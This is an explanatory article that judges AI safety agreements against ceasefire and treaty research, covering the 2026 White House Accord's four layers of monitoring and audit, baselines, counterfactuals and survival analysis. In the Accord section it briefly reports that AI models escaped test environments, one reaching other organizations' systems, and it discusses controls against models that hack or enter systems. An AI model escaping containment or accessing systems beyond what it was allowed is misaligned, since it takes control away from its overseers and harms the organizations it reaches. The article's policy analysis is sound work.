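# Do AI safety agreements change behavior? How to judge them, with evidence from ceasefires and treaties

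## What are AI safety agreements, and why compare them with ceasefires?

AI safety agreements are public promises by companies or governments to limit, test, monitor or disclose their work on advanced artificial intelligence. Most are voluntary pledges that companies make at a government's invitation, and a few are understandings between states. The best-known series began in July 2023, when seven American companies made commitments at the White House. It now includes a wider pledge from a 2024 summit in Seoul, an accord that President Trump signed with the leaders of six companies in September 2026, and a channel between the United States and China for handling AI incidents. The company pledges mostly concern frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable at the time.

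The companies and governments that accept an agreement are its signatories. Whether they kept their word is a different question from whether the agreement changed what they did. A company can keep a promise that it would have kept anyway, or break one and still behave better than if it had promised nothing. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in treaties and more recently, with large datasets, in ceasefires.

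### The agreements of 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to test their systems before release for dangers in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learn about managing risk with one another, governments and researchers. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model) and to help outsiders find and report flaws. The other four promises, which are looser, are to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, prioritize research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy,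 and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company published a report on its model, but it is much harder to tell when a company has failed to "prioritize" something. The commitments were also narrower than they sounded. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, they were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those available in July 2023.

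Eight more companies accepted the same eight commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The White House had called the second round "an important bridge to government action". That action came as an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* treats this as a return to the starting point.

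Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They came from Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, and included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Each company agreed to publish an outline of how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that in the extreme case the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, a promise that no other company pledge in the series includes.

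On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name uses the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed that models of theirs had got out of test environments and, in Anthropic's case, into other organizations' systems. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the Accord, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

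The text is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in ways their makers did not intend.
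2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes whatever they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and sees that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord has no penalty for a company that does none of what it agreed to. It originally had no timetable either, and the dates that the signatories added in December 2026 are also voluntary, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The fullest account of the terms, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), says that the reports go to the board committee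 and does not mention publishing them. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, and they acknowledged that turning the four layers into law might one day make sense. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, complains that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

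Three days before the Accord, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. The channel gives the two governments a way to talk when something goes wrong, but it does not require either to build less or test more.

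### Compliance and effect

Compliance means doing what an agreement says, for whatever reason. Effect means the difference between what the signatories did and what they would have done without the agreement. The Accord illustrates how much the two can differ, because the companies already took some of its measures in some form or had already promised them, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If a company had an external evaluator in August 2026 and still has the same one, doing the same work, the following January, it complies with that part of the Accord, but that part has had no effect on it.

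Timing can also be misleading. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. If it had done so a week later, many people would have credited the Accord.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the agreement. Nobody observes it, so any stated effect is an estimate. The estimate usually starts from a baseline, which is the level of the behavior before the agreement, measured in the same way as afterwards. A baseline can mislead if it covers an unusual period or if the measurement changes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the Accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet", and a baseline from those months alone would make almost any quieter period that followed look like a success for the Accord. Measurement changes if, for example, a company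 hires its first auditor after signing and the auditor finds incidents that nobody had been looking for. The count goes up, though the company's models may be behaving exactly as they did before.

Besides a sound baseline, an evaluator needs an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. Suppose an agreement's signatories had a total of 100 serious incidents in the year before it and 60 in the year after. Suppose also that similar companies that did not sign went from 100 to 70 over the same period, perhaps because customers complained or because the tools for catching such incidents got cheaper. Those changes affected the signatories too. If the non-signatories are a fair guide, the signatories would have had about 70 incidents without the agreement, so an evaluator can credit it with at most 10 of the 40-incident drop.

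The figure is an upper limit because companies that choose to sign may be the more careful ones, which would have improved faster than the rest anyway. It could still be too low if the non-signatories copied practices that the agreement had spread, because some of their 30 would then also be due to the agreement.

### What ceasefires have in common with AI agreements

*Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) defines a ceasefire as any arrangement in which a party to a conflict commits to stop violence temporarily or permanently. This includes truces, humanitarian pauses of a few days and long formal documents meant to end a war for good. Anyone who wants to know whether a ceasefire worked faces the same problem as someone judging a company's promise to hire auditors.

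One reason for the comparison is that a ceasefire is also an agreement between rivals. Each side in a war has reason to fear that the other will use the pause to regroup, and each would like the other to stop first. Frontier AI companies are not at war, but a company that holds back a model for more testing has a similar worry about a competitor that does not. This makes the Accord's lack of penalties more important. If one side breaks a ceasefire, the other can at least shoot back. The equivalent for an AI company would be to drop its own audits because a rival had dropped theirs, which would hurt the public much more than it would hurt the rival.

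Ceasefires also often survive violations, which are acts that break a term of an agreement still in force. Bara and colleagues give several reasons why shooting continues after a ceasefire is declared: the parties need time to put the arrangements in place, the terms may leave it unclear what they prohibit, splinter groups may want to wreck the deal, and a party may cheat on purpose to gain an advantage. Most of these have a plausible AI version. For example, parties could easily dispute the Accord's clause about models that access systems "in unintended ways", as they do unclear ceasefire terms, because the company itself is the authority on what it intended. A single breach is therefore poor evidence that an AI agreement has failed, and the other parties' response may be better evidence.

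The most important similarity for evaluation is that the value of both kinds of agreement lies in the harm they prevent. Twenty shootings in the first month of a truce could be a disaster or a great relief, depending on how many there would have been without it. Similarly, an AI agreement that works will prevent hacks by models and harm from releases, but nobody records the incidents it prevented.

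Ceasefires are much easier to study than AI agreements because there are so many more of them. Conflict parties declared more than 2,000 between 1989 and 2020, and about a third of ongoing civil conflicts have at least one in any given year. Researchers at ETH Zürich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo have built a global dataset of ceasefires, so they can compare conflicts that have a ceasefire with similar ones that don't, or compare ceasefires with and without monitors. Bara and colleagues write that, until recently, scholars largely overlooked ceasefires and treated them as one part of the wider peace process.

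About 70% of ceasefires in the dataset have no provisions for monitoring or verification, so the Accord, which calls for an external auditor, is on paper better equipped than most. But the comparison makes the Accord look stronger than it is, because each AI company hires its own auditor. Ceasefire monitors, where they exist, often sit on a joint commission with representatives of the conflict parties and of outside bodies such as the UN.

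### Where the comparison is weak

Violations of a ceasefire are easier to notice than violations of an AI safety agreement. A shell leaves a crater, and the people nearby know that someone has broken the truce. AI development mostly happens inside data centers, and the buildings reveal little about what goes on in them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that chips, power supply and cooling are all fairly easy to spot, but that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs. To find out whether the cluster had been used to train a forbidden model, an inspector might have to learn things that the owner has good reason to keep secret. Victims can't always report a violation either, since an organization that a model has hacked may not notice, or may not know whose model it was. Much of the public record of such incidents comes from the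 companies themselves, as if most of what was known about a truce came from the two armies.

There are also far fewer cases to study, with only six companies in the Accord compared with more than 2,000 ceasefires. The companies that did not sign are not a clean comparison group either, because some had already signed other agreements. Amazon and Microsoft stayed out of the Accord, but they had signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024.

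AI capability also keeps rising while an agreement is in force. Armies can rearm during a truce, but their rifles change little from the first month to the last. The models a company runs a year after signing may be able to do things that no model could do when it signed. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of hacking incidents will only grow as models get better. A simple before-and-after count of incidents, which is risky in any field, is therefore close to worthless here. Incidents may rise from 100 to 150 under an agreement that works quite well, if they would otherwise have reached 200. They may also fall under a useless agreement, if the new models happen to behave better.

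The promises also differ. Parties to a ceasefire promise to stop fighting, while the Accord lets its signatories continue what they were doing under supervision they arrange themselves. Of the company pledges, only the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with unmanageable risks resembles a ceasefire in form, and it takes effect only if a company concludes that its own model is too dangerous.

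### Arms control as the rival model

Arms control seems like the more natural comparison because it involves dangerous technology, states that distrust each other and the problem of checking what a rival is building. Daley's example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. The resulting treaty left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed on-site inspections. A similar AI agreement might require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computing. Daley expects it to meet the same difficulty, because the more an inspector can verify, the more secrets the inspected side reveals.

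In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that arms control gives AI governance the right template, with red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels. But he argues that it fails as a means of enforcement, because nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. He therefore prefers restraints that each side would want whatever its rival did, such as a channel for emergencies. This is sensible advice for making an agreement hold, but it makes the agreement's effect harder to judge, because each party might have adopted the same restraints without it. Such an agreement can have perfect compliance and very little effect.

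Arms control may well be the better guide to designing AI agreements, but ceasefire research offers a way to evaluate them. We can ask for a baseline and a comparison group without believing that OpenAI and Google are at war, or that they want from an agreement what armed groups want from a truce. Daley limits the arms-control analogy in the same way, calling it "methodological, not strategic", because some arms treaties rested partly on an acceptance of parity, which may be missing in a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly.

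This reply answers the objection that the parties' motives differ. It does not answer the objections about hidden conduct and small numbers, because those concern the data the method needs. Arms control does not solve the problem of small numbers either, because it is rare and so gives researchers few cases to compare. Daley cites work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that tries to explain why it is so rare.

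## When does an agreement that is partly kept count as a success?

Signatories often keep only part of an agreement. A truce may stop the shelling but not the sniping, or five of six signatory companies may hire an auditor. Whether that counts as success depends on what the agreement was for. Researchers had not agreed on what counts as success even for ceasefires, where the aim looks obvious. In *Ceasefire Success*, Clayton, Nathan and Wiehler (2021) argued that this lack of agreement was holding back research on ceasefires, and proposed judging every ceasefire on two separate criteria.

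By definition, every ceasefire has the same immediate objective, to stop the fighting. The underlying purpose, the parties' reason for wanting the fighting to stop, varies widely. *Understanding Ceasefires* lists several, including signalling peaceful intent, building trust, reducing suffering and making negotiations easier.

The purpose also determines how long a truce has to last and where it has to apply. A three-day pause to vaccinate children in one province has succeeded even if the shooting starts again on the fourth day, but a truce meant to last through a year of talks has failed if it ends that soon.

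Counts of deaths or clashes can show whether the fighting stopped, but to tell whether a truce served its purpose, a researcher has to know the particular conflict, including what the leaders wanted and what they did with the pause.

### The four combinations

A ceasefire can pass one test and fail the other, but the 2002 truce in Sudan's Nuba Mountains passed both. Fighting in the area largely stopped, and the truce became a starting point for the wider negotiations that led to the Comprehensive Peace Agreement of 2005. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) includes this process among its nine case studies.

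Cyprus is the usual example of a ceasefire that stopped the fighting and achieved little else. The war there ended in 1974, and the island is still divided. But the ceasefire failed only if its purpose was to reunite the country. One witness told Canadian members of parliament that the peacekeeping mission was a success because its mandate was to stop the fighting, not to reunite the island (openparliament.ca). Many other truces are hard to judge for the same reason. According to a study that *Understanding Ceasefires* summarizes, the parties in more than a third of separatist conflicts since 1989 reached a long truce in which neither side conceded the main issue. Some of these parties may have wanted only a truce.

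The ceasefires in Syria failed both tests. Mediators tried a range of strategies, but no ceasefire or round of talks had stopped the war by the time the introduction to *Ceasefires* was written. The 2018 truce in the Yemeni port city of Hodeidah is harder to judge. UN monitors largely failed to stop the violence, but the port, which handles much of the country's food imports, stayed open.

The remaining combination is a truce that fails to stop the fighting but still serves its purpose. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, where Nathan teaches, says the framework helps identify such truces, though the description can sound like an excuse. Colombia is the example worth examining closely.

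### A broken truce that helped: Colombia, 2012 to 2016

The Colombian government and the FARC, a guerrilla army that had fought it for half a century, negotiated in Havana from 2012 to 2016. They had agreed to talk while the war went on, so for most of that time the only truces were those the FARC declared on its own. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) covers these truces and their effect on the talks.

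In the first two years the truces were short, and the FARC mostly kept to them. They did little to improve public opinion of the talks, because attacks came before and after each truce. Late in 2014, FARC members kidnapped a serving general, and President Santos suspended the negotiations. Sticher attributes the suspension to the public outcry, not to any doubt Santos had that the FARC was serious.

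The FARC soon released the general, and on 20 December it began a truce with no end date. Armed violence fell to levels not seen since the early 1980s, according to *What Are They Thinking?*, a 2015 commentary on the talks. Public support rose. In March, Santos suspended air strikes on the FARC, but the army's ground offensives continued and the FARC's leaders had trouble persuading their fighters to hold back.

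On 15 April 2015 the FARC attacked an army column in the south-western region of Cauca, killing 11 soldiers, according to LatinNews. Santos immediately ordered the air strikes to resume. The FARC maintained its truce at first, then suspended it in May after a large government offensive, and June became the most violent month since the talks began. Public support fell to a record low.

The negotiators kept talking. On 8 July the FARC announced another truce, to start on 20 July, and on 12 July the two sides agreed to reduce the violence and speed up the talks. The FARC extended the truce beyond the month it had promised. In 2016 the parties reached a peace agreement. Voters narrowly rejected it in a referendum, and the parties signed a revised version that November.

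If the long truce was meant to win public support for a settlement, some evidence suggests it worked. Sticher used machine learning to analyze the Twitter feeds of Santos and his main opponent, former president Álvaro Uribe. Santos talked more about the future during FARC truces. Uribe used new FARC attacks to argue against negotiating when there was no truce, but had to rely on the FARC's past when there was one. Sticher concludes that Santos would have been unlikely to rally the same support if the attacks had continued throughout.

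That conclusion rests mainly on one country, and the FARC chose when to declare its truces. It may have declared them when the talks were already going well, in which case the truces were partly a result of progress. The truce made the talks easier to defend in public, but it probably wasn't what kept the negotiators at the table, since the talks survived the weeks without one in mid-2015. The return to fighting may even have helped, by showing both sides how easily it could undo their progress.

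### Violation and breakdown

The attack of 15 April was a violation because the truce was still in force. The truce broke down in May, when the FARC suspended it. An agreement breaks down when the parties stop treating it as in force, which can happen long after the first violation or without any violation.

"Did it hold?" is therefore a poor test of an agreement. The long Colombian truce failed in April if holding means that nobody broke it, and in May if it means that the parties did not abandon it. Neither date shows much about whether the truce helped the talks. This test also favors short agreements. The FARC's early truces held, in that they ended on schedule, but they did less for the peace process than the longer one that collapsed.

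Small violations also make the question hard to answer. Sticher lists the events that caused battle deaths after the July 2015 agreement. The first is the death of one person on the government side on 21 July, the day after the new truce started. A search of news archives found only one sentence about it. Hardly any truce would count as having held if one death that almost nobody reported were enough to break it.

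The other party's response to a violation is a better guide to whether an agreement is working. The political scientist Claudia Wiehler, whose work is summarized in *Understanding Ceasefires*, argues that a party that wants a truce to survive should respond firmly enough to deter cheating but not so harshly that the truce collapses. During two ceasefires in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, mistaken or excessive retaliation could escalate a single incident.

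The same distinction applies to AI agreements. Suppose an auditor discovers that a company trained a model for a month without the monitoring it had promised. If the company admits this and restores the monitoring, it has violated an agreement that is still working, and the discovery is evidence that the auditing works. If the company dismisses the auditor and its competitors do the same, the agreement has broken down. An AI agreement could also break down without any incident, for example if the regular meetings on standards under the 2026 Accord stopped and no one announced that the agreement was over.

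### What a fall in violence leaves out

Clayton and colleagues judge ceasefires by the parties' purpose as well as the level of violence, but a ceasefire can have effects that no party declared as a purpose. Sosnowski (2020) argues that ceasefires can change governing institutions, property and citizenship rights, economic networks and security arrangements. For example, a truce may leave a rebel group running the local courts or give it the standing to deal with foreign governments.

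She classifies 186 ceasefire agreements, all from civil wars since the end of the Cold War, by how detailed the text is and how evenly matched the parties were. Evenly matched parties who write detailed terms tend to get a fairly stable truce, which gives rebels time to consolidate their rule and seek recognition abroad. At the other extreme are "coercive" ceasefires, in which the stronger side more or less dictates a surrender, as the Syrian government did in some of its local truces. These produce very stable military outcomes, so an evaluator who counted only deaths would rank them among the best ceasefires, regardless of what happened to the homes and rights of the people living under them.

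This is a good objection to using violence as the only test. It is a weaker objection to the two-part test, since Clayton and colleagues already tell researchers to consider the political context. But a long enough list of side effects can make any agreement look like a success or a failure. The practical answer is to name the few that matter most before the results come in.

The Accord's most important effect is its influence on who makes the rules. Mascellino notes that Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and said that the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu. If Sacks's view prevails, the Accord may take the place of a law that would have required more. Its effect could then be negative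 even if every company kept its promises. If Amodei is right and a law follows, the Accord may deserve some credit for it. Judging the Accord therefore requires estimating what both governments and companies would have done without it.

### Measuring partial success

Research on environmental treaties offers a way to measure the degree of success. Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz set out the method in 2000 and applied it to European agreements on air pollution, which they found had helped but had fallen short of the best possible result. It is now known as the Oslo-Potsdam score, after the cities where the researchers behind it worked:

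score = (expected without the agreement − actual) ÷ (expected without the agreement − best achievable)

A score of 0 means the agreement made no difference, and a score of 1 means the parties did as well as they could have. The score is negative if things turned out worse than they would have without the agreement.

Suppose 35 serious incidents occurred in a year under an AI safety agreement. Without the agreement there would have been 50, and the best the signatories could have achieved was 10. The agreement prevented 15 of the 40 incidents it could have prevented, so its score is 15/40, or 0.375. The score would be the same even if every signatory had complied fully, but that would mean the agreement asked for too little.

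An agreement can also be violated and still score well. Suppose a more demanding agreement had set a limit of 15 incidents and the signatories had 20. They would be in violation, but the agreement would score 30/40, or 0.75, twice as high as the one that everyone kept.

The best achievable figure is usually above zero. In the environmental version, it is the level of pollution at which a further reduction would cost the countries as a group more than it would save them. For AI, it would be the number of incidents that remained if the companies took every precaution worth its cost, and people will disagree about that cost.

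An evaluator can calculate a separate score for the immediate objective. If four of six companies would have had an external auditor anyway, and all six have one after the agreement, it scores 1 because it added an auditor at both companies that would have lacked one. The same agreement could score 0.375 on incidents, or 0 if the new auditors found nothing or the companies ignored them.

The main objection to the score is that two of its three numbers, the 50 and the 10, are judgments. A critic who thinks there would have been only 35 incidents without the agreement will conclude that it did nothing. A score such as 0.375 also looks much more precise than the guesses behind it.

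Defenders of the method can reply that anyone who says an agreement worked is already guessing what would have happened without it, usually without saying so. Calculating the score requires writing that guess down, so others can test how much the result depends on it. If the number of incidents expected without the agreement is between 40 and 60, and the best achievable number is between 0 and 20, the score could be anywhere from 0.125 (5/40) to 0.625 (25/40). That range is too wide to show which of two similar agreements did better, but every value in it is positive. The sign depends only on whether more than 35 incidents would have occurred without the agreement, so critics and defenders can debate the expected number first and the best achievable number later.

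### The two tests applied to the Accord

Researchers know a ceasefire's immediate objective in advance, but they have to find an AI agreement's immediate objective in its text. The Accord's is to put its four layers of control in place. Its purpose appears in the signed declaration, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg emphasized trust, saying that the basic idea was to give people "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

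The table applies both tests to each layer. The declaration states only a general purpose, so each layer's purpose is inferred from what that layer does.

| Layer | What it requires | What it is for | What would show that the company does it | What would show that it serves its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and after release, and ensure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Catching dangerous behavior before it does harm | Controls running on every frontier model | Fewer serious incidents than there would have been without the Accord |
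| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Stopping controls from failing unnoticed | A team with the authority to demand fixes | Faster repairs than before the Accord |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Finding what the company missed or preferred not to see | A signed contract and a completed assessment | New problems found by the auditor, which the company then fixes |
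| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company acts on them | Giving people above the management the facts and the power to act | Regular meetings and reports straight from the auditor | A release that the board delays or changes because of a report |

In December 2026 the White House's AI task force met the six companies and set a deadline for hiring an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline is 31 December, and the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reported. These dates concern the immediate objective. By February it may be clear whether all six companies have auditors, but not whether their models are safer.

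Compliance is a weaker sign of safety in an AI agreement than in a ceasefire. When the shelling stops, people are safer at once. An audit makes a model safer only if the company lets the auditor see the important systems, the auditor finds a real flaw, and the company spends the time and money to fix it.

Safety and trust can also move in opposite directions. Trust could rise because the companies announce new auditors, even if incidents continue as before. It could also fall because the auditors do their job well and the public learns what they found. An evaluator who followed Zuckerberg's description would have to count that fall in trust as a failure. This is a good reason to judge the Accord by serious incidents first and public confidence second.

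## Do ceasefires reduce fighting, and which ones last?

On average, battle deaths fall after a ceasefire starts. But parties tend to agree to stop when the fighting is at its worst, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. It is similarly hard to tell why some ceasefires last for decades and others for days, because strong agreements may come from wars that were already ending.

### When parties declare ceasefires

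*Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) presents the main source on ceasefires in civil wars, a dataset of 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts and 66 countries between 1989 and 2020. They range from one side's verbal announcement to detailed written agreements between several parties. For each one, the researchers recorded who took part, its purpose, the area it covered and when it ended.

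Most of the ceasefires contained little more than a commitment to stop fighting. In *Does Violence End*, a student paper from the University of Toronto, Yamada (2026) sorted 1,890 ceasefire arrangements from the dataset, all of which had gone into effect. About 75% were this simple, another 18% added ways of checking compliance, and only 6% went as far as disarmament or links to a political settlement.

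In 2023 Clayton, Nygård, Rustad and Strand used the data to ask when parties declare ceasefires, comparing the same pair of opponents at different points in their conflict. Peace Science Digest's *Costs and Considerations for Meaningful Ceasefires* summarizes the results. Ceasefires became more likely when more fighters or civilians were dying. They were fairly common early in a conflict, rarer after about nine months, and more common again after about two and a half years. Mediation made a ceasefire modestly more likely, and so did Christmas, but Eid al-Fitr did not. Rebel attacks on civilians made one less likely.

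The link with deaths complicates comparisons of the weeks before and after a ceasefire. Suppose a war usually kills about 50 people a week but occasionally kills 150. If the parties declare ceasefires only after the bad weeks, weekly deaths will drop from 150 to about 50 even if the ceasefires do nothing.

### Does the fighting fall?

Williams, Hermansen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research*, were the first to use the dataset to test whether ceasefires reduce violence across many countries. They began by comparing weekly battle deaths in a four-week period shortly before each ceasefire with those in a four-week period that began about a month after it started. After they trimmed the most extreme values, deaths were lower by about 2.4 a week in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.8.

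The comparison showed a statistically significant fall in fighting over some numbers of weeks but not others. Longer windows also include weeks before the war began or after it ended, which lowers the averages for reasons unrelated to the ceasefire.

Williams and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to avoid picking a time window. The model assumes that a country is always in a state of non-violence, stable violence or intensified violence, which can't be observed directly. The researchers infer the state from the pattern of weekly deaths and estimate the chance of moving from one state to another each week. They fitted the model to 167 countries from 1989 to 2018 and let those chances differ in the two weeks before a ceasefire and in the five weeks starting with it. They left out local ceasefires, renewals, and ceasefires meant to end a war for good.

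During a ceasefire, a country was about 3.5 times as likely as usual to move from stable violence to non-violence. For a country with average characteristics, the estimated coefficients imply that the chance rises from about 0.9% to about 3% a week. Over five weeks, that is roughly a 14% chance of reaching non-violence, compared with 4% without a ceasefire. So most ceasefires in a low-level war do not bring deaths close to zero within five weeks, though they make it much more likely. The chance of moving from stable to intensified violence also rose during ceasefires, but only to about 0.4% a week.

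Williams and colleagues found that in the two weeks before a ceasefire, a country was more than five times as likely as usual to move from stable to intensified violence. They suggest that each side fights harder to improve its position before the ceasefire takes hold, and that the extra violence then makes a ceasefire more attractive. Using those two weeks as the baseline therefore makes the ceasefire look more effective than it was.

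The model can miss partial successes. If a truce cuts deaths from 40 a week to 20, the country may still be classified as in stable violence. The researchers also added up deaths by country, so deaths in a war with one rebel group can hide the effect of a truce with another. Nor can the model show whether ceasefires cause fighting to fall, because leaders who have already decided to stop fighting may then announce a ceasefire. Yamada compared the twelve months before and after each ceasefire and found a clearer fall in battles between governments and rebels than in violence overall.

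### How to measure how long a ceasefire lasts

Comparing the average length of two types of ceasefire is hard because some ceasefires have not ended. The one in Cyprus has held since 1974, so its final length is unknown. Leaving it out would remove one of the most durable cases, and treating it as if it had ended today would understate how long it will last.

Researchers deal with this by using survival analysis, a method also used in medicine to study how long patients live. They estimate how likely a ceasefire was to break down in each period, given that it had survived until then. This probability is called the hazard. A ceasefire that still holds counts in every period it has survived, so researchers don't have to guess when it will end.

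Suppose the hazard is 10% a month, meaning that 10% of the surviving ceasefires break down each month. Of 100 ceasefires, 90 survive the first month, 81 survive the second, and about 28 survive the full year. If some feature of the agreement halves the hazard to 5% a month, about 54 survive the year, nearly twice as many.

A ceasefire's hazard, or risk of breaking down, changes over time and is often highest at the start. The Cox model, a common form of survival analysis, lets the underlying hazard rise and fall. It estimates only how much a given feature multiplies that hazard, a number called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that, at any given age, ceasefires with the feature are half as likely to break down as similar ceasefires without it.

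How long ceasefires last also depends on what counts as a breakdown. According to *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, most ceasefires have minor failures within the first 10 days, while larger failures mostly occur between 65 and 193 days in.

### Strong terms or favorable circumstances?

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna used survival analysis to study why peace lasts longer after some wars between states than others. She found that it lasted longer after stronger agreements. The provisions that helped included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees from outside states, peacekeepers, and joint commissions where the two sides settle disputes. She argued that these provisions work by changing the parties' incentives, reducing uncertainty about each other's intentions, and keeping accidents from escalating.

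Strong terms may accompany lasting peace without causing it. Two governments that have no wish to fight again lose little by accepting a buffer zone, and their peace might have lasted without one. Fortna tested this by controlling for things that affect the chance of another war, including how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how powerful each side was. Strong agreements still lasted longer when she compared wars that were equally decisive, for example, so a tendency to follow decisive wars doesn't fully explain the link.

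Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accepted that such provisions can help but thought researchers overrated them. A buffer zone will not stop a government that expects to get a better deal by going back to war. They argued that it matters more whether the division of territory and other gains reflects what each side could expect to win by fighting. Ceasefires brought about by pressure from outside powers, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had consistently gone one way, which made it easier to see what the right terms were.

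The dispute is therefore mainly about enforcement provisions, since Werner and Yuen agree that the terms on who gets what matter a great deal. Both sides could be partly right, because the circumstances in which a war ends may affect which provisions the parties adopt. If outside powers that impose a truce also send monitors and peacekeepers, strong provisions will often appear in truces that were likely to fail, and a study that ignores the outside pressure will underestimate the provisions' effect. But if a clear military outcome makes the parties more willing to sign strong provisions, a study that ignores the outcome will overestimate their effect. Fortna controlled for how decisive the victory was, which deals with only part of this second problem, because a war can end indecisively after battles that all went one way.

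Williams and colleagues point out that Fortna's evidence covers only wars between states, and they think her analysis has serious methodological limitations. Wars between states are rare, and no control variable directly measures how much a government wants peace.

Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) take up the practical side of Werner and Yuen's result in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, published by the think tank RAND. They conclude that outside pressure that brings about a ceasefire has to be kept up for a long time, because the ceasefire is more likely to collapse if either side expects the pressure to fade. An AI agreement that companies sign mainly to satisfy a president or calm the public could collapse in the same way, because the companies have less reason to keep complying once attention moves elsewhere.

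### Three designs in civil wars

Most ceasefires today are in civil wars, where at least one party is not a state and may have less control over its fighters. Clayton and Sticher, in *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, studied written civil-war ceasefires from 1990 to 2019. They took the provisions from PA-X, a database of peace agreements, and used conflict deaths to tell whether each ceasefire was still in place.

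One theory is that parties choose a ceasefire design to suit the bargaining problem they face at the time. Sticher describes three such problems in her thesis. Early in a war, the two sides disagree about who would win, and fighting is partly how they find out. Later, both may want a settlement but cannot be sure that the other side will honor it, particularly if it requires them to disarm. Leaders may also fear that making the concessions needed for a settlement will lose them the support of their own people.

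Clayton and Sticher sort ceasefires into three classes. A cessation of hostilities is little more than a promise to stop fighting. A preliminary ceasefire adds compliance mechanisms, such as monitoring. A definitive ceasefire provides for fighters to demobilize and addresses the issue the war was about. Parties still testing each other have little reason to write anything beyond the simple promise, and a definitive ceasefire makes sense only when the parties have more or less agreed on how the war will end.

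The main analysis covered 190 ceasefires, of which 147 ended during the study period. A ceasefire counted as ended when battle deaths passed a set limit or the parties replaced it with a new one. The table gives the results, with hazards calculated from the coefficients in Sticher's thesis.

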